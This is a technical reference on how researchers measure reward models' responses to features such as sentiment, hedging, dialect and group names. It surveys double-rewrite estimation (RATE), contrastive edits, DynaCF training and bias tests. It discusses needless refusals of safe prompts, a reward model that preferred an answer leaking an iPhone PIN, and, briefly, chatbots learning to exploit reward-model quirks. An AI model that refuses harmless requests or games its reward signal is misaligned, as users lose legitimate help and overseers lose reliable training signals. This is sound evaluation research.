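The obvious way to measure a reward model's response to a feature is to sort answers by whether they have it and compare the average scores:

naive difference = average score with the feature − average score without it

Reber and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the negative texts also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. The naive difference then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effects of typos and formatting, which are confounders.

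Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but takes 2 points off any text with typos. If 60% of the negative texts and 20% of the positive ones have typos, the negative texts lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones lose 0.4. The positive texts then score 0.8 points higher on average, although sentiment has no effect. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't shrink this error.

An insulting answer is often also short or careless, so confounding could easily produce a false penalty for bad content. The regression by Revel and colleagues controls only for the properties they labelled.

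### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues define the quantity they want as the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from the statistics of cause and effect:

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

Here y(1) and y(0) are the same answer with and without the feature, and E is the average over prompts and answers. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so a language model has to write the other. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. A single rewrite gives this estimate for each answer:

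r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y) if y lacks it

The researchers told GPT-4o to change only the feature, but it nearly always corrected typos too. In one example, the feature was whether a text starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score. The original text contained typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o then changed the opening back, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6.

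| Texts compared | Scores | Apparent effect of the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | −7.6 and −5.6 | 2 points |
| First and second rewrite | −5.6 and −5.6 | None |

The 2 points came from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites removes them because both texts are free of typos. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this comparison to every answer:

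r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

Averaging these differences gives the right answer under two assumptions. Let W be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, Z the properties that the rewriter doesn't change, such as the topic, and ξ the properties it may change, such as typos.

- The side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o needn't fix every typo, but it has to fix them as often when it makes a text negative as when it makes one positive.
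- The side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the feature and the topic, so r = a(x, W, Z) + b(x, ξ).

For an answer that has the feature, the average difference between the two rewrites is then

a(x, 1, Z) + E[b(x, ξ₂)] − a(x, 0, Z) − E[b(x, ξ₁)] = a(x, 1, Z) − a(x, 0, Z)

The side effects of the first and second rewrites, ξ₁ and ξ₂, come from the same distribution, so the two b terms cancel and leave only the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works when the assumptions hold, but don't claim that they always do.

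One film review in the study shows how the first assumption can fail. The reviewer calls the film the worst movie and says he gave it a 2 instead of a 1 because he is kind. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" and left the rest unchanged, which made the review contradict itself. The score from ArmoRM, one of the reward models tested, fell from 0.088 to 0.078, then rose to 0.084 when GPT-4o changed the word back. The contradiction is a more likely cause of the lower score than the positive sentiment, and it occurs only in the positive version, so a second rewrite can't cancel its effect.

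### Tests of the method

Reber and colleagues checked the estimates on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They replaced the reward model with an accurate sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on a review's length. They built eleven datasets of about 9,100 film reviews each, ranging from one in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew as the correlation between length and sentiment increased, while RATE's stayed near zero.

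They did something similar with ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. As the researchers made the helpful answers more likely to be complex, the naive effect of helpfulness rose, while RATE's estimate stayed almost constant. Nobody knows the true effect here, so a stable estimate could still be wrong, but an estimate that changes with the choice of answers isn't measuring the reward model alone.

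On ordinary datasets, naive estimates tended to overstate the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness and understate the effect of sentiment. A study that compares averages could therefore underestimate how much sentiment affects a reward model's scores.

The company NCSOFT had trained a reward model called OffsetBias to correct biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including its preference for long answers. Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found a smaller preference for length in FsfairX than the naive method did. They also found that OffsetBias had lost this preference but penalized complexity, while ArmoRM had little preference for length and didn't penalize complexity. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the model's scores, so that effects can be compared between reward models that score on different scales.

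### Starting from good answers or from bad ones

RATE also gives separate averages for the answers that originally had the feature and those that didn't. They are the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU):

ATT = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) | W = 0]

If the feature is positive sentiment, the ATT measures how much score positive answers lose when they are rewritten to be negative, and the ATU measures how much negative answers gain when they are rewritten to be positive. Readers may be tempted to interpret the ATT as the penalty for bad content and the ATU as the reward for good content. Reber and colleagues slightly encourage this interpretation when they cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on asymmetric human preferences and add that reward models might be asymmetric too.

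Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. A reward model can't have this kind of loss aversion. It receives a prompt and an answer and has no information about which version came first, so the difference between two given texts is the same in both directions. A gap between ATT and ATU has to come from the texts, as in this made-up example:

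| Review | Score of positive version | Score of negative version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, originally positive | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, originally negative | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ATT is 4 and the ATU is 1. But making review A negative lowers its score by 4 points, and making it positive again raises the score by the same amount. The ATT and ATU may differ because review A contains advice that a negative tone undermines, while B is too short for tone to matter much.

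The two averages still help predict what training will do. If a chatbot already writes politely, the relevant average is how much reward its polite answers would lose if they were made rude.

Reber and colleagues report that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially, as with helpfulness in HelpSteer. Part of such a gap may come from the rewriting. An answer about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that answer helpful again, GPT-4o requested more details, a reply that scored 0.040. It rewrote the answers without seeing the user's prompt, so it could not recover what it had deleted.

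The paper prints a random sample of eight HelpSteer answers with all their scores, and seven of them were originally helpful. For those seven, the average effect is 0.038 with a single rewrite and almost exactly zero with the double rewrite. Since helpfulness surely affects ArmoRM's scores, the double rewrite seems to have failed on these answers. This problem should be smaller for unhelpful answers, because the rewriter first adds information and can then remove it. The ATT for helpfulness could therefore come out lower than the ATU even if the true effects were equal.

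Small samples can mislead in the other direction. The paper also prints ten answers from hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dialogues, rewritten for sentiment. The average effect is 0.030 for the four labelled positive, about twice the 0.014 for the six labelled negative. Most of that difference comes from one answer about a university degree, in which GPT-4o changed what graduates are "able to" do into what they are "unable to" do, making the answer false as well as negative. Without that answer, the average for the positive answers is 0.016 and the gap nearly disappears.

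### Adding a neutral version

A third version of each answer would supply the neutral baseline that the two-way comparison lacks. A researcher would first have a language model rewrite an answer neutrally (n), then write an unpleasant version (b) and a pleasant one (g) of that neutral text, and finally turn both back into neutral texts (n_b and n_g). The two effects are

cost of the bad feature = E[r(x, n_b) − r(x, b)]

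gain from the good feature = E[r(x, g) − r(x, n_g)]

Both start from the same neutral text, so a gap between them can't come from different starting texts, as it can with the ATT and ATU. Every comparison is between two rewrites, so side effects cancel under the same assumptions as before. If the neutral text n_b scores well below the neutral text n_g on average, the unpleasant rewrite probably destroyed something that the rewriter couldn't restore.

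Human raters would have to confirm that b and g are about equally far from neutral, because GPT-4o might write mild criticism and extravagant praise, or avoid real insults altogether. With several grades of unpleasantness and pleasantness, a researcher could compare slopes as well as effect sizes. Reber and colleagues suggest breaking features with several categories into two-way contrasts, but their experiments cover only features with two values. Revel and colleagues didn't separate the two effects in their tone test.

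A few hh-rlhf examples happen to come close to the three-version test. The dataset contains many neutral answers, but the researchers' labeling scheme allowed only positive or negative. For these answers, the original is a rough baseline. The scores are again from ArmoRM.

| Subject of the answer | Plain original | Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What open burning means | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
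| Relaxation techniques | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Popular vegetables | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Cigarettes per day | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.052 |

In three of the four, positive wording made almost no difference and negative wording lowered the score by 0.009 to 0.019. This would be a clear asymmetry if it held in general. For comparison, ArmoRM's scores for single words had a standard deviation below 0.04 in tests by Christian and colleagues.

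This is a hint at most, because four answers are far too few and the originals hadn't gone through the rewriter, so side effects of rewriting don't cancel. The negative versions are also odder than the positive ones. One calls relaxation techniques frustrating to try, and another calls the popular vegetables unpopular, the opposite of what the user presumably wanted to know. The negative wording scored highest for the fourth answer, which is nonsense in every version. Raters might well prefer the plain originals too, in which case the lower scores would be correct.

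### Edits that reverse a single choice

To explain why a reward model preferred one particular answer, which an average effect can't do, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) looks for edits that would reverse the choice. For each of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, clarity and relevance, GPT-4o makes the higher-scoring answer worse and the lower-scoring answer better. To keep each edit small, it first identifies the words that bear on the attribute and then concentrates on those.

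An edit that changes which of two answers the reward model scores higher is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. Together they form a contrastive explanation of the model's choice. For example, if the higher-scoring answer falls below the other when it is made more harmful but not when it is made vaguer, harmlessness mattered more to that choice than clarity.

This method is useful for studying asymmetry because an edit to either answer must change its score by more than the same gap to reverse the choice. The preferred answer's score must fall, or the other answer's score must rise, by more than the original difference between them. Jiang and colleagues tested 150 pairs from each of three datasets on three small reward models from OpenAssistant. The table shows the share of pairs in which at least one edit reversed the choice. For comparison, the researchers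 also asked GPT-4o for 15 random edits of each answer.

| Dataset | Preferred answer, made worse | Other answer, made better | Preferred answer, random edits | Other answer, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, harmlessness | 76% | 85% | 64% | 38% |
| hh-rlhf, helpfulness | 81% | 98% | 84% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 39% | 86% | 5% |

The deliberate edits had different results in different datasets. In the two parts of hh-rlhf, improving the losing answer worked more often than spoiling the winning one. In HelpSteer2, improving the losing answer worked less than half as often as spoiling the winning one. Answers in hh-rlhf are usually a few sentences long, while those in HelpSteer2 run to about 800 words, and a small edit can ruin a long answer more easily than it can make one much better.

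The random edits made the winning answer lose far more often than they made the losing answer win, although nobody had asked GPT-4o to add anything bad. Random changes probably make answers worse more often than better, and this alone can make a reward model look more sensitive to bad content. Counting reversals also doesn't measure how far the scores moved.

To measure the effects of individual attributes, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 pairs from each dataset and kept those on which all three reward models agreed. The only model trained on the harmlessness data was also the one whose preferences on that data reversed most often when the preferred answer became more harmful or less evasive. They compared its ranking of the attributes with that of an otherwise similar model trained on different data. On this dataset, the two rankings were less alike for edits that worsened the preferred answer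 (rank correlation 0.16) than for edits that improved the other answer (0.54).

In Jiang and colleagues' example about betting on dog fights, the preferred answer avoided the question. When GPT-4o added disrespectful language towards the user, an undesirable feature, the reward model trained on harmlessness data scored the answer higher, and two reward models with 8 billion parameters behaved similarly. Rudeness to someone who wants to bet on dog fights may have counted as a firmer refusal. Jiang and colleagues rewrite only once, so a side effect of the rewriting could also explain the higher scores.

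### Using rewrites during training

Counterfactual rewrites can also reduce a reward model's reliance on superficial features during training. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the chosen answer in each preference pair without changing its meaning, then measure how much the difference between its score and the rejected answer's score changes. They give less weight to pairs where this difference depends on style.

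Simple rules, rather than a language model, produce the rewrites. For ordinary dialogue, they remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected one and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. Stricter rules for mathematics and code protect numbers, equations and program logic. A rewrite must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original for ordinary dialogue, 85% for mathematics and 75% for code.

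For pair i, let m be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and m_k the gap after rewrite k of the chosen answer. With K usable rewrites, the sensitivity is

s = (average of |m − m_k|) + μ × (share of rewrites with m_k < 0)

where μ sets an extra penalty for rewrites that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in training is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

and the loss for the pair becomes −w log σ(m). If a pair has a gap of 3 points and two rewrites reduce it to 2.8 and 2.6, then s is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. An average change of 0.9 points is enough to push the weight to its minimum of 0.1. Pairs without a usable rewrite keep their full weight.

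Liu and colleagues trained reward models on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, starting from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard questions are those where style is the least reliable guide to quality.

| Model and training | Hard questions | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary loss | 41.3 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
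| 4 billion, DynaCF | 50.0 | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion, ordinary loss | 49.8 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion, DynaCF | 54.4 | 91.3 | 74.2 |

The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, at 2.6 points overall for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed.

The weights helped only when Liu and colleagues kept recalculating them during training. Weights calculated once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score to 66.4, below its score with the ordinary loss. A reward model that hasn't yet learned any preferences can't be used to identify which pairs will lead it to learn bad ones. Training directly on the rewritten answers as additional preference pairs did slightly worse than using them only to set the weights.

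DynaCF's sensitivity score doesn't measure whether a reward model reacts more strongly to undesirable content, because the absolute value discards the direction of the change. A rewrite that raises the chosen answer's score by half a point counts the same as one that lowers it by half a point. The rewriting rules also don't alter insults or dangerous instructions, so the better safety results don't show that the penalties for such content changed.

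Because the method alters only chosen answers, training with it could weaken superficial rewards more than superficial penalties. It reduces the weight of pairs in which the chosen answer won through flattery or attractive formatting. Pairs in which the rejected answer lost because of a curt tone or untidy formatting keep their weight, unless the chosen answer also depends on style. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected answers may also contain misleading cues, and suggest testing both answers in each pair. Doing so while keeping the sign of each score change would show whether rewarded and penalized cues have effects of different sizes.

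## Penalised topics that people do not rank low

Rewriting an answer can show how much an insult or a hedge lowers its score, but judging whether the score should fall requires a standard outside the reward model.

Reward models undervalue some topics that aren't bad by one such standard, the votes of internet users. Voters placed "Black people" in the top 3% of a list of about 7,500 topics, while ten reward models placed it, on average, in roughly the lowest eighth. The penalty for admitting uncertainty is the clearest case of an undeserved penalty. The evidence on dialect and on harmless questions that sound dangerous is weaker. These studies can show that a penalty is misplaced, but they don't compare it with a bonus for equally desirable content.

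### Three tests of bias

A researcher can test whether a penalty is deserved in three ways:

- Ask people who didn't label the training data to rank the same content. A reward model that agrees with its own raters may only have copied their prejudices.
- Compare answers of equal quality that differ only in the penalised feature.
- Put the penalised word in an answer where it belongs, such as one that quotes a slur to explain it, condemns a crime or teaches history. If the penalty stays the same, the score depends on the word and not on how the answer uses it.

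None of these is decisive alone, because independent voters can be prejudiced too, people may disagree about whether two answers are equally good, and an answer can use a word appropriately and still be poor.

### Comparing reward models with internet voters

The website EloEverything shows visitors two Wikipedia topics, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", each with a picture, and asks which they rank higher. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. In January 2025, Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. They had the ten reward models from their single-word tests score every topic as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

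Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the voters was 0.29, so they agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they agreed on about 78%.

| Topic | Voters' rank | Reward models' mean rank |
|---|---|---|
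| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The reward models ranked "Electronics" almost 3,900 places lower than the voters did, although nobody considers it harmful. Part of the disagreement must therefore have nothing to do with penalties for bad content. The reward models' top answers were mostly about feelings, such as "Unconditional love" and "Hope", while the voters seem to have favoured things that life and civilisation depend on. "Human sexual activity" fell by about 5,900 places and "Black people" by about 6,400, both more than "Electronics", but the raw ranks probably overstate the penalty.

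Christian and colleagues also chose these topics because the discrepancies were striking. Among thousands of topics, some large discrepancies will occur by chance, especially for topics that appeared in few comparisons. The rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six, while "evolution" appeared in 3,195.

The voters ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most reward models placed it well above the bottom. A general overreaction to bad content would have pushed it down. Reward models also agreed less with the voters on the voters' bottom 100 topics (τ = 0.08) than on their top 100 (τ = 0.19). Christian and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that reward models distinguish more finely among high-scoring words than among low-scoring ones.

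The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is small for lists of this length. If two rankings of 100 topics are unrelated, τ typically varies by about 0.07 around zero. Averaging over ten reward models reduces this variation only a little, because the models resemble each other and are all compared with the same human ranking.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that the voters are an imperfect standard. The voters weren't a representative sample and had no incentive to answer truthfully. Unlike the reward models, they saw pictures, and they were asked "which do you rank higher?", which is slightly different from the models' question, "what is the greatest ever?" The topics also came without context. "Sex" may be a good word in a biology lesson and a bad one elsewhere, and a single score can't reflect both.

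### Why the names of groups might score low

The low rank of "Black people" fits a pattern in the single-word scores. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.3, the second-lowest in its vocabulary and slightly below "jihadists". The search for low-scoring longer answers found strings containing "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question.

A low score for a group's name is right when the question asks for the worst thing ever, since calling a group of people the worst thing is hateful. A fairly low score is also defensible for the "greatest" question, because the name of any group is an odd answer to it. It would help to compare these scores with those for the names of other groups, such as "White people" or "teachers". If they score just as low, the reward model penalises group names in general.

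Christian and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data meant to make chatbots harmless. Raters reject hateful answers that mention minority groups. If few chosen answers mention the same groups in a neutral or friendly way, the reward model can learn to penalise the groups' names themselves. Suppose a group's name appears only in the rejected answer in 300 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 100. A reward model that used no other information would learn to subtract ln 3, or about 1.1 points, whenever the name appears.

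Hate-speech classifiers have made the same mistake, flagging harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim" and "mosque" because those words appeared mostly in hateful training examples. This makes the explanation plausible for reward models, but Christian and colleagues inferred it from the scores and didn't test it. Researchers could test it by adding training pairs in which the chosen answer mentions a group neutrally, retraining the reward model and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

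*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* used a recent Skywork reward model to score identical answers to two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher for the white and male versions. This alone may have no effect on training, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. But the reward model also favoured answers written for the version of the prompt they were paired with over answers written for the other version. This can affect training, because it rewards a chatbot for answering different groups differently.

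*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) avoids differences between prompts by putting "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the answer.

### The same answer in another dialect

When two answers have the same content but differ in dialect, it is hard to justify different scores on grounds of quality. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English and mainstream American English. They translated 1,843 non-programming preference pairs from RewardBench into African American English, using 20 rules for grammar and spelling.

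The reward models picked the chosen answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one pair, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but it preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the text was translated.

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its translation into African American English. The researchers ran the same comparison on 2,365 texts that people wrote in African American English, mostly on Twitter, and other people translated into mainstream English. The table shows the number of statistically significant preferences and the effect sizes in standard deviations. Positive values favour mainstream English.

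| Texts | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring African American English | No clear preference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench answers, translated into African American English by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Texts in African American English, translated into mainstream English by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

In both datasets, more reward models favoured the original text than favoured the translation, so the apparent penalty for the dialect could partly reflect awkward translation. Speakers of African American English gave social media posts translated using the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and some of the translated answers contain spellings such as "uploat". Translating each answer back again, as in the double rewrite, would put both versions through the same process.

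The human-written texts are also inconclusive. They had no prompts, so the researchers scored them as answers to an empty prompt, and social media posts are unlike a chatbot's answers.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the penalty depends on the user's dialect, since an answer in African American English should be most appropriate when the user writes that way. The dialect made little difference, as the reward models favoured answers in mainstream English by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations when prompts were translated into African American English, and by 0.39 to 0.96 when prompts were in mainstream English.

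Whether this is a bias depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a finding by Finch and colleagues (2025) that speakers of African American English rated a chatbot using the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. A reward model that steers the chatbot towards standard English could be reflecting these users' preferences. That wouldn't excuse the drop in accuracy, because the choice between a response that refuses and one that leaks a PIN shouldn't depend on the conversation's dialect.

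### Hedged answers

Reward models also penalise phrases such as "I'm not sure". Whether a hedge is undesirable depends on the rest of the answer. It makes a correct answer less useful, but it gives the reader of a wrong answer a useful warning. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose an order that an unbiased reward model should follow on questions it is able to judge:

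r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

In one experiment, five reward models scored answers to four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, so the penalty for hedging often outweighed the credit for being right. The two versions of each answer differed only in the hedge, which makes this much stronger evidence of a misplaced penalty than the EloEverything ranks.

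The researchers then removed most of the penalty without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal state over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction for hedging, and scaled it to length 1 (p). Finally, they removed that direction from the internal state h:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Afterwards, every model preferred the plain version on questions it had originally answered correctly and the hedged version on questions it had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Much of the penalty was therefore separate from the reward models' ability to recognise a good answer.

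Developers can also create a new penalty while trying to remove an undeserved bonus. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. After the expansion, an older reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one more often, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, did so less often.

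The penalty on hedging is harder to judge against human preferences because raters dislike hedging too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an older OpenAssistant reward model with questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. With the plain statement as the neutral baseline, expressing confidence lowered the score by 3.2 points and hedging lowered it by 5.9.

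In this reward model's training data, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Even if that means a split of 41% to 59%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of only 0.4 points. That gap isn't strictly comparable with the model's penalty for hedging, because the texts in the data differ in many other ways and a hedge makes up more of a one-line answer. But the model's penalty is so much larger that training may well have turned a mild dislike into a severe penalty.

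The raters' dislike may be a poor guide to what helps users. Zhou and colleagues asked people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's answers to difficult trivia questions. Participants gained points for relying on correct answers and lost points for relying on wrong ones. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right decision 97% of the time. When it sometimes stated wrong answers confidently, they were right 76% of the time in the rounds with these errors and 86% of the time in the other rounds. So a reward model can match raters' choices and still penalise hedging that helps users make better decisions.

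### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Some safe questions contain alarming words. In one preference pair that Shi and colleagues show, a user asks for tips on performing a "backstab" in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer gives tips, and the rejected one refuses on the grounds that a backstab isn't a safe or positive activity. Pairs like this can teach a reward model to penalise needless refusals.

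Testing whether a reward model judges refusals well takes both harmless and dangerous questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives rules for judging answers to safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a collection of test prompts. The judge should penalise any help with an unsafe request and any unnecessary refusal of a safe one. A reward model that gave every refusal a bonus would do well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the safe ones, so a high score on unsafe prompts alone doesn't show good judgement.

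The most direct evidence that a score can depend on words regardless of context comes from a related kind of network. Safe-RLHF, a method for training chatbots, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model has a meaningful zero, with scores above it marking an answer as unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give examples of harmless answers that it marked as unsafe:

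- A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer said that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It scored 0.80.
- A user wanted to get sensitive information from government databases. The answer refused, calling social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) dangerous and unethical. It scored 0.70.

The second answer condemns what it names, so penalising it looks plainly wrong. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords. However, these are selected examples that don't establish an error rate, and the researchers were promoting a rival cost model. The examples also don't show how the criticised model scores harmful answers to the same prompts. If it gives those answers much higher costs, it can still tell refusals from real help, but it puts the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place. A general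 reward model may behave differently from a network trained to detect harm.

Some developers add a second source of reward to prevent needless refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a chatbot on harmless prompts with the average of two rewards. One comes from a Skywork reward model and the other from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the answer is a refusal. The researchers evidently didn't want to rely on the reward model alone to discourage refusals, but their choice doesn't show how the reward model scores refusals.

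### When equally good answers get different scores

Reward models often score equally good answers differently, so a score gap between two matched answers may have nothing to do with the feature under study. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They illustrate it with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The table shows scores from an early Skywork reward model.

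| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, yet their scores differ by 6.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means raters would choose Strýcová over Hsieh more than 99% of the time. Farah, a correct answer, scored below Sock, a wrong one.

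Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities separately, treating any gap up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon question was 83%, but its specificity was only 25%.

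Ordinary benchmarks mostly test discriminative ability, so they can miss this problem. Suppose each step in quality adds s points to the score, and random noise adds or subtracts up to s/2. A better answer then always outscores a worse one, so the reward model ranks every benchmark pair correctly. But if two answers count as tied when their scores differ by at most a fraction ε of s, the model's specificity, the share of equally good pairs it scores as tied, is ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, that is only 19%.

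This variation sets a noise floor for any claimed asymmetry. Using the neutral, bad and good versions of an answer from the first part of this reference,

cost − gain = 2r(x, y₀) − r(x, y_bad) − r(x, y_good)

If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in a single penalty has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.4σ. The noise in the asymmetry, which is the penalty minus the gain, has a standard deviation of √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. Measuring an asymmetry as precisely as a penalty therefore takes three times as many prompts. If σ is 4 points, a researcher needs about 130 prompts to measure a penalty with a standard error of half a point, and nearly 400 for an asymmetry. Careful rewrites need fewer prompts because the versions share most of their text and therefore much of their noise.

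Using more prompts doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one side. Djokovic is much more famous than Cabal or Farah, and his higher score may reflect how often his name appears in text, like the higher scores for common words in Christian and colleagues' tests. If pleasant wording is also more common than unpleasant wording, the same preference for common words would inflate every bonus. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a chatbot can learn to exploit such differences during training. They propose scoring each answer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then using the variation in scores to group answers into ties.

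A study of asymmetry could measure the noise floor directly by scoring several equally good neutral answers to each prompt. A penalty of 2 points means little if the scores of those neutral answers differ by 5 points.

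## Where an asymmetry could come from: the labels, the loss and the pretrained model

If a reward model penalises bad content more than it rewards good content, the cause could be the raters' choices, the loss that fits the scores to those choices, or the pretrained language model. The loss is the easiest to rule out, because it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score with equal force. The raters' choices are the most likely cause, since a feature gets a large weight when it reliably determines which response raters choose, and some bad features may do so more reliably than good ones. The pretrained model affects which values score high, but no one has shown that it affects bad content more than good.

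### How a feature gets its weight

Take the simplest possible reward model, which looks for one content feature and ignores everything else. An answer scores w if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Pairs in which both answers or neither have the feature always have a gap of 0, so they don't affect w. That leaves A pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature and B pairs in which only the rejected answer has it. The Bradley-Terry loss over these pairs is

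loss = −A log σ(w) − B log σ(−w)

It is lowest where its slope is zero:

−A σ(−w) + B σ(w) = 0

Since σ(w) / σ(−w) = e^w, the solution is

w = ln(A / B)

The weight is the log odds that the answer with the feature wins. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* counted the occurrences of two pieces of text in the hh-rlhf training set. We can use those counts to calculate the weights for two of the features that lowered scores in that study.

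| Text | Pairs with it only in the chosen answer | Pairs with it only in the rejected answer | Share of these pairs it won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 17% | −1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 42% | −0.33 |

The standard error of such a weight is about √(1/A + 1/B), or 0.08 for the web address and 0.10 for "I don't know", so neither penalty is likely to be due to chance. When Riggs and Brinkmann ablated the "I don't know" feature, one answer gained 1.23 points, nearly four times the penalty estimated from the counts. But that answer came from the pairs with the largest score gaps, so this gain probably overstates the usual penalty.

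The commenter also pointed out that 199 pairs contradict the rule, because the rater preferred the answer with the web address. The reward model may get those pairs wrong, or other features may outweigh the penalty. The counts don't show that raters disliked the addresses themselves. If answers with web addresses were more often off-topic, a reward model that could detect off-topic answers would penalize the address less.

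The formula depends on how reliably a feature wins or loses, not on how often it occurs. A feature that loses 19 of 20 comparisons gets the same weight as one that loses 1,900 of 2,000, although the first estimate is much less certain. The severity of a fault matters only if it changes which answer raters choose, because the label is the same whether the rater found an answer slightly worse or revolting.

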